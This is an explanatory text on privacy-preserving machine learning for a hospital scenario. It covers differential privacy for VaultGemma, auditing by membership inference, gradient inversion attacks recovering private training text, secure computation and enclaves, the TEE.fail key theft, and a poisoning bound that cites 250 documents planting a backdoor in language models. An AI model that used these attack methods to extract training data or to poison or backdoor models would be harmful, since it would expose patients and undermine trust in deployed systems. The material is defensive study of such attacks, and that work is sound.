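VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 for each sequence and treats repeated sequences as separate records, but some documents entered its dataset up to seven times. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, the general rule multiplies ε by seven and guarantees only an ε of 14, which is too large to limit membership inference in practice. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of VaultGemma, say that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence. This slightly overstates the guarantee, because an ε of 2 still allows one sequence to make a result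 7.4 times as likely.

They chose sequences because web text has no clear owners, and recommend protecting whole users where the data allows it. Even then, text is hard to divide up, because a patient's illness may come up in her sister's emails, and a guarantee for each author would cover the sister. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) gives the difficulty of finding a suitable unit as one reason differential privacy does not fully match what people expect when their words end up in a training set.

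### Checking a claim of differential privacy

A proof of differential privacy applies only if the program that runs matches the one in the proof. For example, Google first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise. If it had kept the uniform batches but calculated ε as though they were randomly sampled, the published ε would have been wrong.

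An audit can catch such errors by running a membership inference attack on the developer's own training program. The auditor trains many models with and without a known record and measures how well an attack tells them apart. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate)

If the attack detects 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and δ is tiny, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3.0. A vendor who claimed an ε of 1 has therefore made a mistake, provided the auditor ran enough trials to rule out luck. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a claimed ε is correct. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a free library that includes auditing tools as well as the clipping, noise and accounting that VaultGemma used.

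The final version of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, came out in March 2025. In it, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) organise the conditions for a meaningful guarantee as a pyramid and list common mistakes as "privacy hazards". The draft had ε and the unit of privacy at the top, and the security of the data and the way an organisation collects it further down, since a failure there undermines everything above. Besides a large ε and a badly chosen unit, it warned about these hazards:

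- **Comparing unlike guarantees.** Other versions of differential privacy use different numbers, which developers convert to ε and δ. In the draft's example, a single guarantee converts to an ε of 1.45 if δ is 0.01, or 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could advertise the smaller figure without improving anyone's privacy.
- **Publishing other results from the same data.** If the hospitals release a private model and also publish exact patient counts, the model's guarantee does not cover the counts.
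- **Writing the code from scratch.** The draft recommends well-tested libraries, because small errors in the noise can break the guarantee without any visible sign.

Such guidance is needed because there are few standards. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The hospitals should ask that vendor for the ε, the δ and the unit of privacy. NIST's *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposes a public database of how organisations use differential privacy, which would let buyers compare such answers.

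### The cost in accuracy

Critics of private training point first to results like VaultGemma's. Ramesh and colleagues found a more specific problem: privately trained models make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They asked it to write articles on some of the same topics and used another language model to check each claim against the originals.

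| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the benefit of the new articles, and all of it on AI topics at ε = 8. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the original article supported a claim, but the judges also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

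A model that never learns a rare fact is doing what differential privacy requires, but it writes something false instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts even with 60. These thresholds come from a very small experiment and don't carry over to large training runs. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions, largely because its enormous batches dilute the noise.

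More data and computation can recover accuracy at the same ε, which is also the main reply to the objection. Sinha and McKenna found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual, and they expect further research to narrow the gap. Scaling up helps Google more than it helps five hospitals that have a few thousand letters and can't easily get more data.

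### Large budgets and public data

Near and Darais's draft reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations use values between 1 and 20. At ε = 8, the formula hardly limits membership inference, as the table of detection rates shows, so critics can fairly say that such a guarantee provides little privacy.

A large privacy budget can still protect against training-data extraction, even when it offers almost no protection against membership inference, because it limits the recovery of information that is hard to guess. Suppose a letter contains a random nine-digit patient number that appears nowhere else. An attacker with a model trained without the letter has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. If the letter was in the training data, an ε of 8 limits that chance to about three in a million, plus δ, however the attacker queries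 the model.

Defenders also reply that real attacks succeed far less than the formula's worst case allows. This is often true, but the evidence comes from tests with known attacks, as did the evidence for defences against prompt injection that later failed. A developer who relies on this reply gives up the main advantage of differential privacy, a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

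To keep accuracy high, many developers start with a model trained on public data and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues object that this can create a false sense of security, because the original model may have memorised personal information from the web, and private fine-tuning won't remove it. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-J's knowledge from its original training after private fine-tuning. This is good for accuracy but suggests that memorised personal details would survive too.

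If the hospitals fine-tune this way with a small ε, they keep their promise to the patients whose letters they use. They would mislead people only if they called the whole model private. Pretraining privately, as Google did, avoids this problem but takes much more computation. Using only public data doesn't fully solve it, because *How to DP-fy ML* points out that the line between public and private data is blurred and depends on context. A patient who describes her illness on a support forum has made it public, but she may not expect a chatbot to repeat it.

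### Small groups

The same noise matters more when there are fewer people to count. At ε = 1, the noise in the hospitals' tumour count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is 0.14% of a count of 1,000 but 14% of a count of 10. NIST warns in its presentation of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias in this way.

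Training can have a similar effect. If only 30 scans show a rare type of tumour, the model will probably get them wrong at first, so their gradients will be long and clipping will shorten them the most. With so few scans, there is also less signal to outweigh the noise. The model could then do well on average while missing the rare tumour.

The hospitals can measure accuracy separately for each group and collect more scans from patients with the rare tumour. Raising ε would also help, but it would weaken the guarantee for the patients who are easiest to single out. This objection has no complete answer, because strictly limiting the influence of each record also limits what a model can learn from a small number of records.

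### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects only the training data. If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot, the company running the chatbot can read it, whatever ε it used in training.

Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. A thief would have the hospitals' model but could learn no more about any single patient than the guarantee allows, because the proof already assumes that the attacker has the whole model.

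Differential privacy also leaves facts about the whole population available. In the earlier drug example, a differentially private model could still reveal the link between gene and dose, since it would learn the link from thousands of other patients. Near and Darais note in the draft that differential privacy does not prevent people from making inferences about you. It limits only the inferences that depend on your own data.

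Finally, differential privacy does not protect the raw scans. An intruder who copies them from a hospital's server gets them without any noise. Whoever runs the training program has similar access, because the program must calculate the exact gradient for each scan before clipping it.

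## Computing on data that must stay hidden

Secure computation can keep the raw scans hidden even from whoever runs the training program. Its simplest form, additive secret sharing, needs only addition.

### Adding up counts without showing them

Three of the hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare tumour they have treated in total. Hospital A has treated 12, B has treated 30 and C has treated 7, and none wants to reveal its own count. They agree to work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each hospital splits its count into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the count.

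| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's count | 45 | 80 | 87 | 212 | 12 |
| Hospital B's count | 51 | 9 | 70 | 130 | 30 |
| Hospital C's count | 66 | 20 | 21 | 107 | 7 |
| Column sum, last two digits | 62 | 9 | 78 | 149 | 49 |

Each hospital keeps one share, sends one to each of the others, and adds up the three it then holds. It publishes only the last two digits of that sum. Hospital A adds 45, 51 and 66 to get 162, so it publishes 62, while B publishes 9 and C publishes 78. These add up to 149, and the last two digits give the correct total, 49.

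No single share reveals a count. Even the two shares that B sends away, 51 and 70, reveal nothing about B's count, because the share B keeps could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different count. More computing power would not help an eavesdropper, whereas most encryption is secure only because breaking it would take too long.

If A and B pool their counts, they can still subtract 42 from the total of 49 and learn that C treated seven patients. As with the earlier tumour counts of 61 and 62, the leak comes from the published answer, so only changing that answer, for example by adding noise, would reduce it. The method also assumes that everyone follows the rules. A hospital that publishes a false column sum changes the total without anyone noticing.

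### How model updates reveal scans

Federated learning keeps the raw scans at each hospital without any cryptography, but the coordinating server still sees every hospital's update.

For a simple model, the server can recover a scan from its gradients by division. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a bias, and converts the total to a probability. With the usual loss, the gradient for the bias is the prediction error, and the gradient for each pixel's weight is that error times the pixel's brightness. If the model gives a tumour probability of 0.7 to a scan labelled "tumour", the error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. A server that receives gradients of −0.15 and −0.06 for two pixels' weights divides both by −0.3 and gets the pixels' brightness, 0.5 and 0.2. If the hospital averages gradients over several scans, the same division gives only a blend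 of the scans.

Deep networks need a more indirect attack. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that a server could start from random noise, calculate the gradient it would produce as an image, and adjust the image until its gradient matched the real one. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the gradients of deeper, trained networks by matching the gradients' direction instead of their exact values and favouring smooth images. More recent attacks use image-generating models to fill in plausible detail, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes extensions to large batches and to leaks that build up over many rounds.

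Text is harder to reconstruct than images because an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly, as they can a pixel. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers overcame this. The DAGER attack checks which words in the vocabulary are consistent with the gradient. It recovers text almost perfectly when the vocabulary is small, but the search is slow. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), another attack recovered up to 92.9% of the private training text.

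That figure is a best case, and attacks often do much worse on modern language models. *TIGER* (2026) warns that these failures may reflect the limits of the attacks, which can require heavy computation or be sensitive to small numerical errors, more than the safety of the updates. Large batches offer some protection by mixing many texts into one gradient, but *SOMP* (2026) presents an attack designed to separate them again. A hospital that relies on large batches may therefore be protected only against existing attacks, much like the developers whose filters stopped only known prompt injections.

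### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One hospital adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

Take the three counts again as if they were updates. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 61. Modulo 100, the hospitals send:

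- A: 12 + 40 + 25 = 77
- B: 30 − 40 + 61 = 51
- C: 7 − 25 − 61 = −79, which becomes 21

The server adds 77, 51 and 21 to get 149, which is 49 modulo 100. This is the sum of the original values because the masks cancel out. A real update contains millions of numbers and needs a separate mask for each, but a pair of participants can generate all their masks from one short shared key.

If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the masks 25 and 61 do not cancel and the sum is useless. In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google solved this by having participants secret-share their keys beforehand, so those who remain can reconstruct the missing masks. They reported that the protocol used less than twice the traffic of sending unprotected updates.

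Secure aggregation prevents a server from reconstructing scans from one hospital's update, but the server can still attack the sum of the updates. If four of five hospitals collude with the server operator, the operator can subtract their updates from the sum to obtain the fifth. The masks that hide each update also prevent an honest server from checking whether an individual update is malicious.

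### Multiplying secrets

The same idea extends to whole models. In multiparty computation, a clinic could split a scan into two shares and send them to servers run by different companies, which would calculate shares of the prediction and return them to the clinic. Each server can add shares on its own, but the servers must exchange messages to multiply them.

Suppose that they hold shares of 6 and 7 and need shares of the product. Beforehand, they received shares of two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and of their product, 6. They jointly reveal the differences 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4. These reveal nothing about the secrets, because neither server knows the random numbers. The product is then

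(4 + 2) × (4 + 3) = 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 6 = 42

Both 4s are now public, so each server can calculate its share of every term without sending further messages. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, so practical systems prepare large quantities of them in advance.

The protection depends on the servers not pooling their shares. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems that use multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or both to run language models and similar networks on hidden data. Of these, 55 assume "semi-honest" parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can, and only four defend against parties that break the protocol. Some systems add a third server or a trusted dealer that supplies the random numbers. This makes the calculation faster but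 gives the clinic another organisation to trust.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The clinic encrypts its scan and keeps the key. The server computes on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted answer.

A toy version of RSA, an older encryption method, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, the clinic cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. The server multiplies 8 by 31 and again keeps the remainder, which is 17. To decrypt, the clinic raises 17 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder, which is 8. This is the product of 2 and 4, although the server never saw either number. This toy version is easy to break and can only multiply. Modern schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough to build much more complicated calculations.

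Recent systems for language models use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which works on approximate numbers and packs many of them into one encrypted block. The server can perform only a limited number of multiplications on a block before it has to refresh the block through a slow operation called bootstrapping.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that holds the model's weights in readable form while the customer holds the only key. The encryption hides the prompt's content from the server but not its length. This arrangement suits the hospitals' service well, because the hospitals would not have to reveal their model, nor the clinics their scans. For joint training, though, no hospital should hold the key alone, so the hospitals would need a scheme in which all five must cooperate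 to decrypt.

### Why non-linear functions are expensive

A language model alternates between matrix multiplications and non-linear functions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The matrix multiplications take most of the time on ordinary hardware, but Das and colleagues find that the non-linear functions take most of the time under secure computation.

Comparisons are difficult in secret sharing. A server that holds the share 45 cannot tell whether the hidden count is above 20, because the answer depends on all the shares together. The servers have to run a special protocol, which needs extra messages or material prepared in advance. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) measured how long this takes on BERT-base, a small language model. In Sigma, the best earlier system of its type, the non-linear and related steps took 56% of the running time. Their system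 streamlined those steps and reduced the total from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds.

In homomorphic encryption, the server can only add and multiply, so it has to replace each non-linear function with a polynomial. The exponential function in softmax is close to 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. At x = 0.5, the polynomial gives 1.63 instead of 1.65, but at x = 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1. A wider range of inputs needs a longer polynomial, with more multiplications and more bootstrapping. A few unusually large values inside a language model can therefore slow the whole calculation. Fan and colleagues spread out these values with techniques from earlier research, but they also need safety margins in case a new prompt produces values outside the expected range.

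These approximations do not necessarily make the model less accurate. *Cerium* (2025) reports that encrypted BERT-base scored 69.3% on a language test, the same as the ordinary version. Ma and colleagues found differences of at most 0.6 percentage points across their tests.

### Time and traffic for a language model

The table gives published figures for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A GPU is a graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs such models. The figures for Sigma, PUMA and BumbleBee come from the audit by Das and colleagues.

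| System | Who does the calculation | What the time covers | Time | Data sent or prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS | Two servers that do not collude | One pass over 64 tokens, 8 billion parameters | 10.6 s | 160 GB of single-use key material |
| Sigma | Two servers and a dealer | One pass, 7–13 billion parameters | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB sent, plus 255–419 GB of key material |
| PUMA | Three servers | One generated token, after processing the prompt | 164 s | 2.1 GB sent |
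| BumbleBee | Client and server | One generated token | 832 s | 5.6 GB sent |
| TurboFHE | One server, with homomorphic encryption | A 128-token prompt, 8 billion parameters | 85.3 s on one GPU, 21.6 s on eight | Encrypted input and output |
| Themis | One server, with homomorphic encryption | A 128-token prompt, 8 billion parameters | 366.4 s on one GPU | Encrypted input and output |

You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the TurboFHE figures in *TurboFHE*, and Fan and colleagues built the Themis system. The two times cover reading the prompt but not writing a full answer.

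These figures cannot be used to rank the systems. For example, Sigma took only 10.9 seconds when Ma and colleagues ran it on newer GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 64 tokens. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for PUMA, but the 164 seconds in the table excludes the prompt. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one with directly comparable published results.

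Still, all these systems are far too slow for normal use. At PUMA's rate, a 300-token report on a scan would take nearly 14 hours and require the servers to exchange 630 GB. Running time also depends on the network. Ma and colleagues estimate that their 1.15-second BERT-base run would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance link. Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, even without network communication.

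Das and colleagues report that the largest model run in a conventional system for computing on hidden data has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest ordinary models have passed a trillion. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they project two minutes to several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. Nobody has measured the projected times, but their order of magnitude did not change when Das and colleagues varied their assumptions.

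In a faster design, *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the customer's computer calculates the non-linear functions unencrypted and sends the server only masked inputs for the matrix multiplications. With data-centre GPUs on a fast link, the customer's side spent 19–27 milliseconds per token on a 72-billion-parameter model, excluding the time to prepare the masks. Each multiplication needs a round trip, so the method is impractical over a slow connection. It also requires a model with public weights, so hospitals that sell access to their own models cannot use it.

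### The cost of hidden training

Training makes the problem much worse because it repeats the calculation for every example. Suppose the five hospitals want to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model on 3,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens. If they processed the letters in pieces of 64 tokens at FuseFSS's speed, one pass through them would take about three days and 3.7 million GB of key material. Larger batches would reduce both figures, but the hospitals would also have to go through the letters several times and calculate gradients, which usually takes about twice as much work as the predictions.

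Multiparty computation is more realistic for training a small model on a table of patient measurements. For large networks, federated learning with secure aggregation has far less overhead because each hospital trains on readable data and uses cryptography only to combine the updates. However, every hospital sees the shared weights during training, whereas multiparty computation could keep them hidden until training ends.

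### Trusted execution environments

In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the processor works on unencrypted data but encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's administrator cannot read the data through the operating system. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors, and Nvidia offers similar protection for GPUs.

A clinic also needs to know that it is sending the scan to a real enclave running the right program. Remote attestation provides this check:

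1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The clinic verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the clinic encrypts the scan so that only that enclave can read it.

Attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to check that the program is safe. If a flaw causes the expected program to write scans to a log, the attestation will still be valid and the scans will leak.

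Enclaves are much faster than cryptographic methods because the processor does ordinary arithmetic inside them. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a language model ran 13 times slower on an unprotected Intel processor than on an unprotected GPU, and 14 times slower in an enclave on the Intel processor. Most of the slowdown came from using the processor instead of the GPU, so protected GPUs are important for large models. *EnclaveX* (2026) combined a processor enclave with a protected GPU and found that its attestation system added no measurable delay. But the baseline was a machine already running in protected mode, so this result does not include the delay from the mode itself.

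### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. The service runs on servers with Apple's own chips. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can inspect that software.

Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* presents as a direct competitor. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a system that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, inside what the company calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. The system's ordinary processors use AMD's enclave technology, according to The Hacker News (2025). Early uses included suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries of voice recordings.

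Google says that only attested programs can run on these machines, that administrators cannot get into them, and that the machines check one another's attestations before sharing user data. TechInformed reported that an outside auditor validated the initial design. With these measures, users need not trust every Google administrator, but they still have to trust the company as a whole, because it designs the AI chips, writes much of the software and runs the data centres. An audit of the initial design also cannot confirm how later versions behave.

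### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. An attacker with physical access to a server places a device between its processor and memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt memory in a predictable way, so patterns in the recorded data can reveal secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack came weeks after two others on the same kind of hardware.

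The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result, because someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. A clinic would then send its scans to a machine whose operator can read them. SecurityWeek explains that the stolen keys also let the researchers undermine Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI programs without it.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what the technology is designed to resist. This leaves cloud customers exposed, because the cloud company has physical access to every server and is one of the parties an enclave is supposed to keep out. Guards, locked cages and background checks can reduce the risk, but the customer has to trust the cloud company to provide them.

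The researchers attacked commercially available servers, so their results do not show that Google's custom machines are vulnerable. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists custom motherboards with protection against physical attacks among its defences. Those physical defences matter more because Private AI Compute uses AMD's technology.

### Choosing a method

The hospitals could reasonably combine these methods, for example by using secure aggregation for training and an enclave for the clinics' scans. The table covers only the protection of data during the calculation, not of the result.

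| Method | What stays hidden | From whom | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive secret sharing of a total | Each hospital's count | The other hospitals | The others do not all pool their information | A few short messages |
| Federated learning alone | Raw scans, unless someone reconstructs them | The coordinating server | The server does not attack the updates | Sending an update every round |
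| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each hospital's update | The coordinating server | The server follows the protocol and does not collude with too many hospitals | Up to about twice the traffic |
| Multiparty computation | Inputs, and often the weights | The servers doing the calculation | The servers do not collude and usually must follow the protocol | Seconds to minutes per pass or token, with gigabytes of data |
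| Homomorphic encryption | The customer's input and answer | The server | The encryption is too hard to break | 21.6 s or more for a 128-token prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Trusted execution environment | Inputs, and the weights if needed | The machine's operator and other customers | The chip is sound and nobody tampers with it physically | A small slowdown on the same processor, but a large one without a GPU |

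## Where robustness and privacy help or hinder each other

The five hospitals want a model that answers correctly under attack and doesn't reveal information about their patients, so they would have to run several defences at once. Some of the same mathematics helps with both aims, but some defences against one attack make a different attack easier.

### A privacy guarantee that also limits poisoning

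The limit that differential privacy sets on each record's influence holds even if an attacker wrote the record. Suppose a dishonest radiologist adds three scans to the training data. Call the clean data D₀ and the data after each addition D₁, D₂ and D₃, and let S be all the models that misread one particular patient's scan. If δ is zero, the definition applies to each addition in turn:

Pr[M(D₃) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(3ε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

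Similarly, k added records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. The table shows this limit for a misreading that has a 0.1% probability on clean data.

| ε | 1 poisoned record | 3 records | 10 records | 250 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.27% | No useful limit |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.0% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
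| 2 | 0.74% | 40% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 1, the guarantee gives useful protection against three records but practically none against 250, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested, because the multiplier for 250 records has 109 digits. An ε of 0.01 would still give some protection against 250 records, but it would need so much noise that the model would probably be useless. Altering an existing scan counts as two steps, a removal and an addition. A small δ changes little when k is small. For example, a δ of 0.00001 adds about 0.01 of a percentage point to the limit for three records at ε = 1.

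Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state this limit in terms of the number of records an attacker must change. The attacker tries to minimize a quantity such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. Cutting the expected value of that quantity to a tenth requires changing at least ln(10)/ε records, which is 24 at ε = 0.1 but only three at ε = 1.

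Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two simple kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished weights. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the bound implies, but better attacks could also exist, and they leave the question open.

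### Treating pixels as records

Differential privacy can also protect against evasion if the "records" are the pixels of a single scan. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea as PixelDP. Two versions of a scan count as neighbouring datasets if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. The network adds random noise at an early layer, and the service averages the scores from many noisy runs.

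If the noisy scores satisfy the definition with δ at zero, no change within the chosen size can raise or lower an average score by more than a factor of e^ε. Suppose ε is 1 and the averages are 0.90 for "tumour", 0.08 for "no tumour" and 0.02 for "unreadable". An attacker can lower the first score to no less than 0.90/2.718 = 0.33 and raise the second to no more than 0.08 × 2.718 = 0.22, so "tumour" still has the highest score. In general, this guarantee requires the top score to be more than e^(2ε) times the second-highest, or about 7.4 times at ε = 1. A δ above zero requires a slightly larger margin.

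The noise can go inside the network because further calculations on a differentially private result preserve its guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore certify predictions of a large ImageNet classifier without analysing its later layers. Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing later gave a larger certified radius.

PixelDP's noise hides small differences between versions of the scan that a clinic submits, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the patients whose scans trained the model. Private training does this by hiding whether a particular scan was in the training set. A developer who wants both guarantees has to add noise for both purposes. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) proposes a training method that combines the two guarantees.

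### From a robustness certificate to privacy

Robustness can also protect privacy. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a smoothed model certified to give the same answer for every input within a distance R of a patient's record. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which of those inputs she submitted. If the certificate is wrong with probability α, an observer choosing between her record and a neighbouring one is right with probability at most ½ + α/2, which is 50.5% when α is 0.01.

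One experiment tested how smoothing a model affects privacy, using insurance records and an attacker who knew everything about a patient except her age. Without smoothing, the attacker could use the model's answer "high risk" to narrow her age to a median range of 23.5 years. The heaviest smoothing widened the range to about 30 years but lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 84.2%.

A model inversion attack on a face-recognition model that returned only names succeeded 73% of the time. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. More noise cut the success rate to 4%.

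For images, the experiment is better evidence than the theorem. The theorem guarantees only that a scan is hidden among others a small distance from it. Those scans would look nearly the same to a person, so the guarantee conceals little about the patient. The attack failed instead because it works by making small changes to an input and checking whether the label flips, and smoothing removes many of the flips. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so an attacker who made larger changes might do better.

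Jin and colleagues' comparison of smoothing with private training is weak. Private training lowered accuracy to 61.7% to bring the attack down to 17%, whereas smoothing achieved the same rate with 95.0% accuracy. But the privately trained models had values of ε above three million, far too high to guarantee any privacy. The comparison therefore shows that a little noise during training is a poor defence against this attack, but not how private training would perform at an ε of 1 or 8. Jin and colleagues expect that it would ruin the model's accuracy. They present smoothing as a complement to differential privacy. They also found that smoothing hindered distillation partly by making the original model worse.

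### Adversarial training and membership inference

In 2019, Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal tested whether defences against adversarial examples make membership inference easier. Across six defences, the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) rose to as much as 4.5 times its level under ordinary training.

Adversarial training covers a small region around each training scan, so each scan shapes more of the model's behaviour, and the model often becomes much more robust around those scans than around new ones. An attacker can measure that difference. But the attacker's advantage, like average accuracy, does not measure how many patients an insurer could identify with confidence.

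Conversely, differentially private training may reduce robustness. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite three papers from 2020 to 2023 with this result. In one of them, Franziska Boenisch and colleagues also found that poorly chosen settings could make a private model look more robust than it was, because its gradients no longer gave the attack a useful direction. Hsu and colleagues also cite papers in which privacy and robustness reinforce each other, and consider the relationship unresolved.

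A developer may have many models of nearly equal accuracy. If an attack succeeds against one, the developer can switch to another that relies on different features. But each model an attacker sees reveals more about the training data. In experiments on COMPAS, a US dataset about reoffending, more diverse collections of decision trees were more accurate under attack but also let an attacker reconstruct the training data with less error. The leak depends on disclosure, so a developer could limit it by keeping spare models secret until they were needed.

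### Defences against model inversion

The most detailed evidence of a conflict comes from face recognition. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) examined three defences against model inversion. Two, MID and BiDO, penalise a model during training for retaining too much information about its input images. The third, TL-DMI, trains much of the network on public images and uses private images only to fine-tune part of it.

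The main experiments used FaceScrub and CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. The attacker had the model's weights and an image generator, and searched for generated faces that the model would assign to a chosen person. Leakage was the share of these faces that a separate classifier recognised as that person. Torp and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on the same models to measure their accuracy on adversarial examples.

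Every model, including the undefended ones, scored zero at the usual limit of 8/255, so the tests allowed only much smaller changes. The table gives results for one large network, ResNet-152, on FaceScrub, with the size of the change measured in brightness steps.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, 0.13 steps | Accuracy under attack, 0.64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
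| No defence | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models that leaked less were easier to fool. Across 18 models, a regression on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack accounted for about 95% of the variation in leakage. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the regression used four predictors for only 18 models, and some of the estimates are very imprecise. One percentage point less leakage was associated with a loss of 5.4 points of accuracy at 0.13 steps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3. The pattern also has exceptions, such as MID on CelebA, which reduced leakage and raised accuracy under attack at 0.64 steps.

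The changes are so small that they are more useful for understanding how the models work than for judging practical danger. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so a change of 0.13 steps would disappear when the attacker saved the file. At 8/255, the undefended models already had no robustness, so the defended models could not be less robust.

Torp and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features a model uses. Some features, such as the shape of a nose, are visible to people and survive small changes to the image. Others are faint patterns that predict the right name but are invisible to people and easy to disturb. When a model relies on the faint patterns, an attacker has little to build a recognisable face from but can fool the model with tiny changes to the image.

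### Whether memorisation or visible features cause the leak

The rival explanation is that models leak faces because they retain too much information about their training images. Torp and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- They adjusted BiDO until its own measure of retained information fell from about 74 to 2 in the first part of the network. Leakage rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.
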